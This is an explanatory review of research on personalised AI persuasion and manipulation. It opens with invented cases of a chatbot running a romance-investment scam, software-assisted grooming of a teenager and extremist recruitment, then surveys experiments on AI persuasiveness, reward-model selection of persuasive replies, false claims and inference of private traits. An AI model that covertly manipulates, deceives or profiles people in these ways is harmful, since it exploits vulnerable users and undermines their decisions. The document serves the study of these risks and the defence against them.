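# Personalised AI persuasion and manipulation: scams against older adults, exploitation of minors and extremist recruitment

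## What counts as manipulation and how its effects are measured

Personalised AI persuasion is the use of AI, chiefly chatbots, to change what people believe or do through messages tailored to each person. Salespeople, canvassers and confidence tricksters have always adjusted their words to the listener, but each can talk to only a few people at once. A chatbot can hold a great many conversations at once, without anyone having to read them. Health services can use this ability to help smokers quit, but criminals can also use it to empty people's bank accounts. Fraud against older adults, exploitation of minors and recruitment into extremist movements are uses of particular concern. The following invented cases illustrate each use.

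In the first hypothetical case, a 74-year-old widower receives a text message that seems meant for someone else. The sender is a chatbot run by a fraud gang, and when he replies politely, it keeps the conversation going. Over three weeks he mentions his late wife, his garden and a savings account that pays too little, and the chatbot talks with him about each. Posing as a woman, it then says it has done well from an investment and asks him to try it with a small sum.

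In a second hypothetical case, a 14-year-old girl posts on a gaming forum about a quarrel with her friends. An adult writes to her from an account with the name and photograph of a boy her age. Software drafts the adult's replies, which copy her slang, take her side and arrive at any hour of the night. After ten days, the adult asks her to send a photograph and tell no one about it.

*Hypothetical case 3: an aggrieved young man.* A 22-year-old man who has lost his job complains about it in the comments on a video. Someone invites him to a private chat, where a chatbot asks what happened and tells him his dismissal was part of a plot against people like him. It praises him for seeing the truth. Weeks later, it asks him to join a closed group, and then to do something for the group.

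In all these stories, the persuader reaches the person, learns about them, tailors the message to them, gains their trust and asks for an action. *Digital grooming* (Lorenzo-Dus, 2023) examined the language that real offenders use, comparing adults who lure children online, extremist groups that recruit and drug dealers who seek customers, and found that their practices have much in common. The comparison does not include scams against older adults, so for scams the parallel rests only on the similarity of the steps.

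### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) divide it into two forms in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. Manipulation can also work without falsehood. For example, a fraudster can exploit a widower's real loneliness to hurry him without, at that moment, telling him anything untrue.

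In this scheme, coercion is not a form of persuasion. The coercer makes refusal unbearable, typically with a threat, and the victim understands what is happening. If the account in the teenager's case obtains a photograph and then threatens to publish it, it has moved from deception to coercion. This crime is known as sextortion. El-Sayed and colleagues still class milder threats as manipulation, such as when a chatbot says it will end the conversation unless the user complies.

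Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as covert influence that steers a person's decision by targeting their weaknesses. This definition fits the pensioner, who would stop replying if he knew who was writing and why. It fits nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips badly. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) points out that people always notice these when subjected to them, yet most people would call them manipulative. The philosopher Robert Noggle instead argues that a manipulator induces a mistake in the target, which may be a faulty mental state (such as a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger) or a choice against the target's own better judgement. This account covers both trickery and pressure, though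 it is open to doubt whether people who yield to pressure always act against their better judgement.

The choice of theory makes little difference in the three invented cases, since each involves a hidden identity and a false story. It matters more for a commercial chatbot that nobody set up to deceive but that has drifted into tactics that keep users talking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several answers to whether software can manipulate without intending anything. One drops the requirement of intention, another says that software manipulates only in a looser sense, and a third, following the philosopher Michael Klenk, counts any influence as manipulation if it operates with no regard for whether it shows people good reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the question by defining manipulative *outputs* according to how a text is likely to affect its reader. This is the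 practical choice for research because researchers can inspect transcripts without having to establish intent.

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm that manipulation can cause. Process harm comes from the manner of influence, which bypasses a person's reasoning and so wrongs them even if nothing bad follows. Outcome harm is the damage that follows, such as lost savings, an injury or a ruined friendship. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm without process harm. In their example, someone feeds a child a nutritious meal for good reasons, not knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Manipulation can also benefit a person despite the process harm. A friend who uses a manipulative tactic to stop a woman going back to an abusive partner may do her a great deal of good, though an honest method still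 seems like it would have been better.

Tailoring, the fitting of a message to information about the person, causes little process harm by itself. Advice to rest is more useful to someone with a history of burnout if it takes that history into account. But the same information makes manipulation more effective, as when someone prone to anxiety receives a message designed to frighten them. Real conversations also mix rational persuasion and manipulation. A fitness coach may cite sound research on exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session, so classifying a single tactic is often easier than classifying a whole conversation.

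The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes process from outcome. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how far the model changes beliefs or actions (efficacy).

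A true but one-sided argument is the hardest case to classify. Suppose a chatbot lists six real advantages of an investment but omits the heavy fee for early withdrawal. El-Sayed and colleagues include such cherry-picking among their mechanisms of persuasion, with an intermediate risk of harm. Yet barristers and canvassers routinely select their facts, and few people think this alone makes them manipulators. The important questions seem to be whether the listener knows they are hearing an advocate and whether the missing fact would have changed their mind.

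In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots (2026)*, 95.7% of the chatbot's claims scored above the researchers' threshold for accuracy, so false information was not the main source of its influence. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced the effect. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions (2026)*, researchers instructed a model to get participants to sign a petition without revealing that it meant to persuade them. On the covert-influence view, that instruction is enough for manipulation, even if the arguments are true. On the definition of El-Sayed and colleagues, it depends on whether the concealment led to a worse decision. Under either definition, checking only for false statements would not detect the concealment.

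### Language models, system prompts and post-training

A modern chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict which words come next. It writes by making these predictions repeatedly. Two kinds of intervention can turn a general model into a persuader.

The simpler one is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the conversation starts and that the user normally does not see. The operator can change it by typing new text. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, used one to make an otherwise ordinary assistant argue against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everybody, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation.

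Post-training takes more work. It is training that a model receives after it has learned from general text, and developers use it to shape the model's behaviour, such as by making it follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. They can also use it to make a model more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used more than 56,000 conversations to train a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies by how far they are likely to shift the other person's belief. At every turn, the system generated at least twelve candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score.

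### How a persuasion experiment works

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses what has become the usual design. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, or to a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. Afterwards, everyone rated the statement again.

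Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in politics, age, stubbornness and everything else, so a difference between them afterwards must come from the conversation or from chance. The control group shows how much opinions would have changed anyway. People sometimes answer the same question differently the second time, and talking to a chatbot may itself alter some opinions. Half the topics in *DeliberationBench (2026)* concerned relations between people and chatbots, so any chat might have taught participants something relevant. The control participants therefore talked with a chatbot too, but about travel.

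The persuasive effect is the average final rating in the persuaded group minus the average final rating in the control group. In an invented experiment, two groups of 1,000 people rate the statement "The city should charge cars to enter the centre", and both start with an average rating of 40. After the conversations, the persuaded group averages 52 and the control group 42. The persuaded group rose by 12 points, but the control group rose by 2 without persuasion, so the effect is 52 − 42 = 10 points.

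It is tempting to read this as "10% of people changed sides". The number does not mean that. If 50 is the dividing line between opposing and supporting the charge, very different movements produce the same average (the control group, for simplicity, stays still):

| What happens in the persuaded group | Average shift | Share crossing from opposition to support |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves from 20 to 30 | 10 points | 0% |
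| Everyone moves from 45 to 55 | 10 points | 100% |
| One person in ten moves from 0 to 100, the rest stay put | 10 points | 10% |

An average shift in opinion can't be translated into votes or decisions without knowing where people started. Velez and colleagues reported one result in several units, which shows how much the choice of unit matters. A single openly persuasive conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12% of its length. On one of their three questions, when they counted only outright support as a yes, the same conversation increased the share of people on the side it argued for by 21 percentage points (with a 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, of roughly 17 to 25). They also gave the effect as 0.36 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average,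 and dividing by it lets researchers compare studies that used different scales.

Counts of people who switched sides need a control group too. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of the participants who at first opposed the statement supported it after talking with an AI. Some of them would have switched after a chat about an unrelated topic, so the 48% figure does not by itself measure the effect of persuasion.

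### What these experiments leave out

Most participants are adults whom researchers recruit online and pay. They have agreed to take part and they stay for the conversation, so the studies skip the first step in the invented cases, which is reaching the person and getting a reply. Velez and colleagues compared this usual design with something closer to daily life. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant and, for some of them, had it slip in arguments about basic income over eight weeks. The effect was 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of what one open conversation achieved. Four in ten people in the covert group never came across the subject, but that explains only part of the difference. Passing remarks were also less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject, since the estimated effect on those who did receive an argument was still only 0.068.

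This reassuring result does not carry over directly to fraud or grooming. The assistant, instructed to avoid suspicion, had to wait for users to bring up money or work, whereas a scammer chooses the subject and can press it for weeks. But the researchers also chose an issue on which few people hold firm views and paid participants to keep using the assistant. Laboratory results can understate the danger at one step of the sequence and overstate it at another.

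The topics are also mostly harmless. Moving a slider on a question of transport policy has no consequences for the participant, which makes it very different from handing over a pension. Participants also give most ratings within minutes of the conversation ending. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants a month after one of their 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained, which is a lot for a chat of a few minutes.

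The last limit is ethical, so better funding would not remove it. No ethics board could let researchers randomly assign pensioners to a real fraud or children to a groomer, and Akbulut and colleagues give this as their main reason for measuring effects that fall short of serious harm. Researchers have to learn about the harm itself from police files, complaints, court cases and interviews with victims. Those sources cover people who realised what had happened and reported it, and they have no control group to show how many would have lost their money to a human phone scammer.

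## How persuasive AI is compared with people, and why

Until 2025, experiments did not clearly show whether language models persuade better than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants that directly compared models with humans. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so the true figure could easily be zero. The individual results varied far more than chance would explain, with some favouring the models and others the humans.

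Much of this evidence comes from old models and a weak format. Five of the twelve comparisons tested GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used static messages, which people read but could not reply to. The human persuaders were often weak too. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, pointed out that humans in earlier experiments typically earned nothing extra for succeeding, so they paid their own human persuaders for success.

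In their main experiment, one of the seven in the pool, people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Most had a partner in a chat window, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic. For each question, the partner had secret instructions to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one, and human partners earned money when the quiz taker followed them. Quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human. Claude's lead was small when it argued for the truth (88.6% against 85.1%) and larger when it argued for a falsehood (45.7% against 35.4%). People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Those with a partner got 62.4% right when a human tried to mislead them and 55.1% when Claude did.

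Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the humans, but its lead shrank by roughly a point with each question, mainly when it was arguing for wrong answers. Quiz takers who had stuck to a right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). They showed no such reaction to human partners. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had a clear advantage over humans only at misleading people. For that comparison, the researchers reused the human figures from the first experiment instead of randomly assigning new participants.

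Newer models have done better. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 Americans and compared them with campaign advertisements. A video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents by 13.5 percentage points. Chatbots arguing the same case raised it by 20.3 points on average. The video on the minimum wage failed to play, so the researchers estimated its effect by adjusting a figure from an earlier experiment for differences between the participants. That estimate was 5.9 points, against 13.6 for the chatbots. Their second experiment had no human comparison. The only direct comparison is therefore between one advertisement on one issue, lasting no more than a minute, and chats in which the bot typically wrote more than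 600 words.

### Against champions and professionals

Evidence that AI is more persuasive than an advertisement does not show that it is more persuasive than a skilled person in a chat, because an advertisement cannot answer objections. Hackenburg and colleagues made this second comparison in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which human and AI persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The first three experiments concerned ten British policy questions. A typical conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

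The researchers sought out skilled human persuaders and motivated them to do well. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 laypeople and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, let them vote on which issues to argue, and paid them to research those issues. Finally, they hired professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The table shows each group's persuasive effect.

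| Persuaders | Number | Preparation and reward | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laypeople | 132 | No preparation; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week ahead; £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | Three hours of practice; prizes up to £1,000 and a bonus per conversation | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research; same prizes and bonus | 8.3 |
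| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About eight hours with a coaching tool; same prizes and bonus | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | An instruction to persuade with information | about 13 |

The margins of error on the human figures are 1.5 to 2 points either way, so the order among canvassers, tournament winners and debaters is uncertain, but the AI was clearly more persuasive than all of them. Its lead appeared on each of the ten issues and did not depend on the humans' choice of style. In most human conversations, the persuaders relied more on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening than on facts. The AI's lead over those conversations was 6.0 points, about the same as over the rest.

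Averages could hide a few very persuasive individuals, so the researchers estimated each person's effect separately. Because each person held only a limited number of conversations, they used a method that pulls extreme scores towards the group average. The best individual, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points. Without the adjustment towards the average, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance if everyone were exactly as persuasive as the AI.

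The coaching let debaters talk with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own past conversations, see how far each had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may have had no effect. It may also have helped a little, since the gap between them and the AI, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points.

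Limiting the AI to human speed and message length removed its measured advantage over the debaters, which coaching them had not done. Normally the AI answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In one arm, the researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write messages of human length. The models did not keep reliably to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted the target every day to bring the overall average into line. Under these limits, the AI's advantage over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Conversations with the slowed AI had as many exchanges as those with the fast one, so the number of exchanges can't account for the difference.

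### Real money, and what was left after months

Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to give up money, not just change their opinions on policy. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. The share of participants who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who donated gave about 13 pence more.

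The AI's lead is large in relative terms, but the sum is tiny, and participants had received it as a windfall minutes earlier. The canvassers also had to type, whereas they normally work by voice, often face to face. The experiment shows that the AI's advantage extends to a decision about real money, but it cannot show how people behave when their savings are at stake.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among the conversations the researchers could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The researchers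 did not preregister this follow-up, but it covers a much longer period than the earlier one-month measurement.

How much this fading matters depends on the persuader's purpose. A political campaign that talks to voters in spring would lose most of its gains before an autumn vote, but a fraudster only needs the victim to stay convinced until the bank transfer is made, which can happen the same afternoon.

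### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to how much information it can deliver, which they measure by counting fact-checkable claims, whether true or false. "The scheme would cost £2 billion a year" is such a claim, while "we owe it to our children" is not. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 10 claims to 20 is associated with about the same gain in persuasion as going from 20 to 40.

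A correlation across 13 averages is weak evidence that claims cause persuasion, because the groups with many claims also wrote more and wrote faster. Three other results make the explanation more credible. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, no clear difference between humans and AI remained. When they analysed the numbers of words and claims together, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion. Slowing the AI lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points, but lowered their sense of being understood by only about 7. These results don't fully isolate the effect of claims, since the slowed AI also differed in length and speed.

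In three earlier experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the style of argument directly. The 76,977 participants, all British adults, each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which was randomly given one of eight sets of instructions. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Those told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Models told to appeal to the listener's own moral values, or to listen at length before arguing, did worse than those given the simple instruction, although both techniques have a good reputation among human campaigners. Across the eight styles, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its strength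 is very uncertain because the plausible range ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

Chen and colleagues used the same instruction to supply information and got a different result. In their second experiment, it raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut the effect of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Across all models combined, it made no difference. They also rated 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. The use of named sources and numbers had no association with opinion change, while urging people to do something, such as contacting a politician, had the strongest. These associations may not be causal, because a chatbot may suggest action mainly to people who are already changing their minds. Using many sources and figures is also not quite the same as making many claims. But the drop for GPT-5 came from a randomised comparison, so an instruction to add facts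 clearly does not help every model.

The cleanest test of the ingredients comes from conspiracy beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had a model argue against it. They then removed possible causes one at a time:

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
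| AI told to inform, with no aim to persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long, with a third fewer claims | 13.8 |
| No facts, evidence or reasoned argument allowed | 3.8 |

Removing the facts took away most of the persuasive effect, but shortening the replies did not, even though it cut 8 or 9 of the 26 claims in an average conversation. These comparisons could reliably detect only large differences, of six or seven points, so longer replies with more claims may still be modestly more persuasive. The ban on facts also removed sources and reasoning, so it doesn't show which of the three matters most.

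The two lines of research are consistent if the relevance of claims matters as well as their number. People in the conspiracy experiments had just written down their reasons for believing, so the model could address those reasons with evidence. A person with a vague opinion about a transport policy gives the model no specific reasons to address, so a long list of claims is more likely than a short one to include something that matters to them. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this possibility and two others, that each claim adds a little weight and that people take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. They can't distinguish between the three with their data.

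Liu and colleagues proposed confident language as an alternative explanation. Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often than the humans in their quiz did, and this statistically explained part of its advantage. In the 2026 policy experiments, the AI used fewer such words than the humans and still outperformed them. Confident language may help with quiz questions that people are guessing at, but AI can be more persuasive than people without it.

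All of these findings concern arguments. A chatbot that befriends a lonely widower by asking about his garden makes few claims, and their number does little to explain why he would trust it.

### Conversation, model size and the choice of replies

The *Levers* experiments also found that conversation makes AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting with the AI. The conversation moved opinion 41% more than the message with one model and 52% more with another. This may partly explain why the older studies, which relied heavily on static messages, found no advantage for AI. Still, the message alone achieved 66% to 71% of the conversation's effect. When Costello and colleagues replaced their conversation with a single message that answered the person's stated belief, the message achieved an estimated 79% of the conversation's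 effect.

Larger models, as measured by the computation used in their original training, were slightly more persuasive. Ten times more computation was associated with 1.6 extra points of persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size, but that OpenAI had post-trained differently, differed by 3.5 points. Tailoring the conversation to information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

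The researchers also trained for persuasion directly, with the reward model that the previous section introduced. The procedure works as follows:

1. The training records paired each past conversation with the person's opinion before and after it.
2. From these records the reward model learned to predict, from a conversation up to any given point, how persuasive it would turn out to be.
3. In a new conversation, the chatbot drafted its candidate replies to the person's latest message (at least 12, and 20 in the third experiment). Language models choose words partly at random, so the drafts differed.
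4. The reward model scored every draft, and the system sent the best.
5. The person answered, and the system repeated the drafting and scoring for the next turn.

Suppose the reward model predicts that a draft quoting a cost figure will leave the person at 54 out of 100, while the other drafts score between 47 and 52. The person sees only the draft with the cost figure. The chatbot becomes more persuasive without learning anything, because the system discards its weaker drafts.

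This selection among drafts added 2.3 points on average for open models, which anyone can download and modify. It raised a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, possibly because their drafts resemble one another. The small model's result matters for misuse because a group that runs its own modified model does not have to get past a commercial service's safeguards and does not need the largest computers.

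Training a model to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations did not make it significantly more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found a gain from imitating persuasive texts, but they tested static messages and started from a model they had already trained on conspiracy material, so the two results are hard to compare.

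### True and false claims

When models make more claims, they can also make more false ones. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The share fell when models were told to supply information, from 78% to 62% for the later version of GPT-4o and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. Selection by the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about two percentage points. The conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive moved opinion by 15.9 points, and almost 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with averages of 9.4 points and 16%.

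Despite this pattern, the evidence suggests that lies don't persuade better than facts. In one arm, the researchers told a model to invent its information, and it was no more persuasive than when they asked for real information. That test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all three experiments, a larger number of inaccurate claims brought no extra persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. False claims seem to be a by-product of a model having to keep producing material.

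In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and that people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Whether a partner's claims were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). This is most likely because few people know what a housing scheme costs or how many patients are on a waiting list, and they can't find out in the middle of a chat. The quiz takers who resisted Claude's wrong answers could do so because they already knew the right ones.

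The loss of accuracy may also be a weakness of particular models. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested a newer model with the same instruction to persuade. The model made 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the *Levers* experiments, and, as the previous section mentioned, nearly 96% of its claims met the study's standard for accuracy. The two studies differ in other ways, so the newer model may not explain all of the improvement, but a chatbot can evidently be both persuasive and accurate. Since the audience cannot tell accurate messages from inaccurate ones, accuracy depends on whoever builds and runs the chatbot, and a fraud gang has no reason to care about it.

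### Paid volunteers and real audiences

One objection is that paid volunteers reading a series of long messages about housing policy may be easier to persuade than people busy with everyday tasks, and may also want to please the researchers.

The researchers give several reasons to think the measured persuasion was real. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that participants in the *Levers* experiments could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, yet they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead appeared in participants' first session, before they had become practised, and was statistically clear in 45 of 49 subgroups by age, politics and other characteristics. Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that inattention or politeness would be unlikely to produce changes that were still detectable months later. This is a good argument,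 but it supports only the small part of the effect that lasted.

They concede that people who would never choose such a conversation may respond differently, and that a campaign would find it hard to get 14 minutes of a stranger's attention outside a paid survey. They also concede that the number of people who see a message may matter more than how persuasive it is. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, passing remarks from an everyday assistant had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation, which suggests that these limits are large.

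The objection weakens the comparison between AI and humans less, because both faced the same volunteers. But the setting may still have favoured the AI. A person paid to read will read a 294-word reply that an impatient person might skip, and with short messages the AI only matched the best humans. The experiment also stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for an answer, which real canvassers and criminals can do. All the persuaders were strangers to the volunteers, so the results do not show that AI would be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor. The results also do not cover speech, where people may be more or less persuasive than in text.

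The difference between study volunteers and the public is less reassuring for fraud than for politics. A gang that sends thousands of opening messages does not need to hold the average recipient's attention. It ends up talking with the few who keep replying, and they, like the volunteers, have chosen to stay in the conversation.

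## How a system fits its message to one person

The longer people talk with a chatbot, the more they tell it about themselves. To tailor a message, a system must collect these facts, pick out the relevant ones, and adapt the message to them. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) tested models on all three steps using real users' conversations and found weaknesses in each step.

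### What people state and what models infer

People volunteer a lot of personal information to chatbots. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in about a third of the 1.24 million messages. A chatbot can also draw out more than people would otherwise say. In a randomised trial with 502 people, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan and Such, 2025), chatbots instructed to elicit personal details obtained significantly more of them than ordinary chatbots did. The most effective ones used the social side of conversation, and people saw little risk in talking to them.

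Models can also infer facts that a person never stated. Someone who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers often make this unusual manoeuvre. The example comes from *Beyond Memorization*, an early demonstration by Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023). They gave nine models the comments of 520 real Reddit users and asked for eight personal attributes, including location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time overall, ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. Even after commercial software removed place names and other direct clues, GPT-4 got the person's location right in about 55% of cases, down from 86%.

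That test counted an answer as right if it matched the judgement of human readers, and the researchers kept only the judgements that the readers were quite certain of. The 85.5% therefore applies to facts that a careful person could also have found. The models' main advantage was that they needed about a hundredth of the money and far less time.

Newer studies compare the guesses with what people report about themselves. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used the histories of 208 Reddit users who had displayed their age or sex on the site, after removing comments that directly stated the answer. The system got sex right for 88.5% of users and age for 80.8%, counting an age range as correct if it contained the true age. The comments it cited as evidence made up about 3% of a typical user's total. Given only those comments, a model could still infer the attribute about half the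 time, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of comments picked at random.

Zaman and Garimella had more mixed results with chat histories. After they removed messages in which people described themselves, a model inferred country with an F1 score of 0.86, gender with 0.76 and age bracket with 0.51. F1 combines the share of a group's members that the model finds with the share of its guesses that are right, and a perfect score is 1. These scores are averages, and the model still mistook half of the women for men and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. A fraudster could not have relied on it to find older people, though newer models may do better.

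Personality is harder to infer than sex or age. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a model's estimates after a guided conversation correlated at 0.38 to 0.58 with the results of a standard questionnaire. Even for the trait it estimated best, the estimates accounted for only about a third of the differences between people. Earlier work with Facebook posts had reached correlations of 0.29 to 0.33, so a chatbot that can ask questions seems to learn more than one that only reads. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes from one conversation about mental health, the highest number in the study.

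### Profiles, purchases, memory and the body

Public profiles can add a person's name, employer and career history to what they write under a pseudonym. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then had an AI agent search the web for each person. The agent correctly identified 67% of them, and nine in ten of the identifications it made were right. People who publish such a link are probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

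Data brokers, which compile and sell personal records, can supply a person's address, age or purchases, so a system does not have to infer them. Search and viewing histories, which advertisers have long used, contain different clues from chats. Zaman and Garimella compared the two for 212 Indian participants and found that searches were better for inferring religion and income, while chats were better for inferring age, education and voting preference.

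Commercial assistants increasingly store what users tell them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports that in June 2026 ChatGPT began to let users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories". Stored information helps an assistant give relevant advice, but it can also reveal private facts about the user to other people. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave assistants access to the records of invented users and had them write routine messages for those users, such as hotel bookings. If an assistant asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies, the recipient can guess that the traveller has diabetes. When told to protect privacy, three of the five models named the sensitive fact in fewer than 1% of cases. But another model that saw only the request and the replies could still identify the fact within three guesses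 in 16% to 25% of cases, after a correction for lucky guesses.

Wearable devices can give a chatbot information that the user never typed. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received these measurements at every turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and choose its tone accordingly. The measurements are ambiguous because excitement, effort and annoyance can all change them. In a preliminary test, judges could tell almost every time that the chatbot was adapting its tone to an emotion, but nobody tested whether it had identified the right emotion.

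### From a profile to a reply

The simplest way to use a profile is to add it to the system prompt. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of this in a five-day study in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot. For one group, a model turned each person's answers to a long questionnaire into a short description, so that a score of 4 out of 5 became a phrase such as "often stays on task". For another group, the researchers added a summary of the earlier conversations at the start of each day. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues added each person's opinion on the issue and their written reason for it.

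Developers can also train a model to tailor its messages. Hackenburg and colleagues trained models on past conversations and each participant's opinion, reasons and nine other facts, such as age, gender and party. They gave the same information to a reward model, which could then score possible replies for that person instead of for people in general. For example, a draft about heating bills might score well for a pensioner in an old house and badly for a student in a hall of residence.

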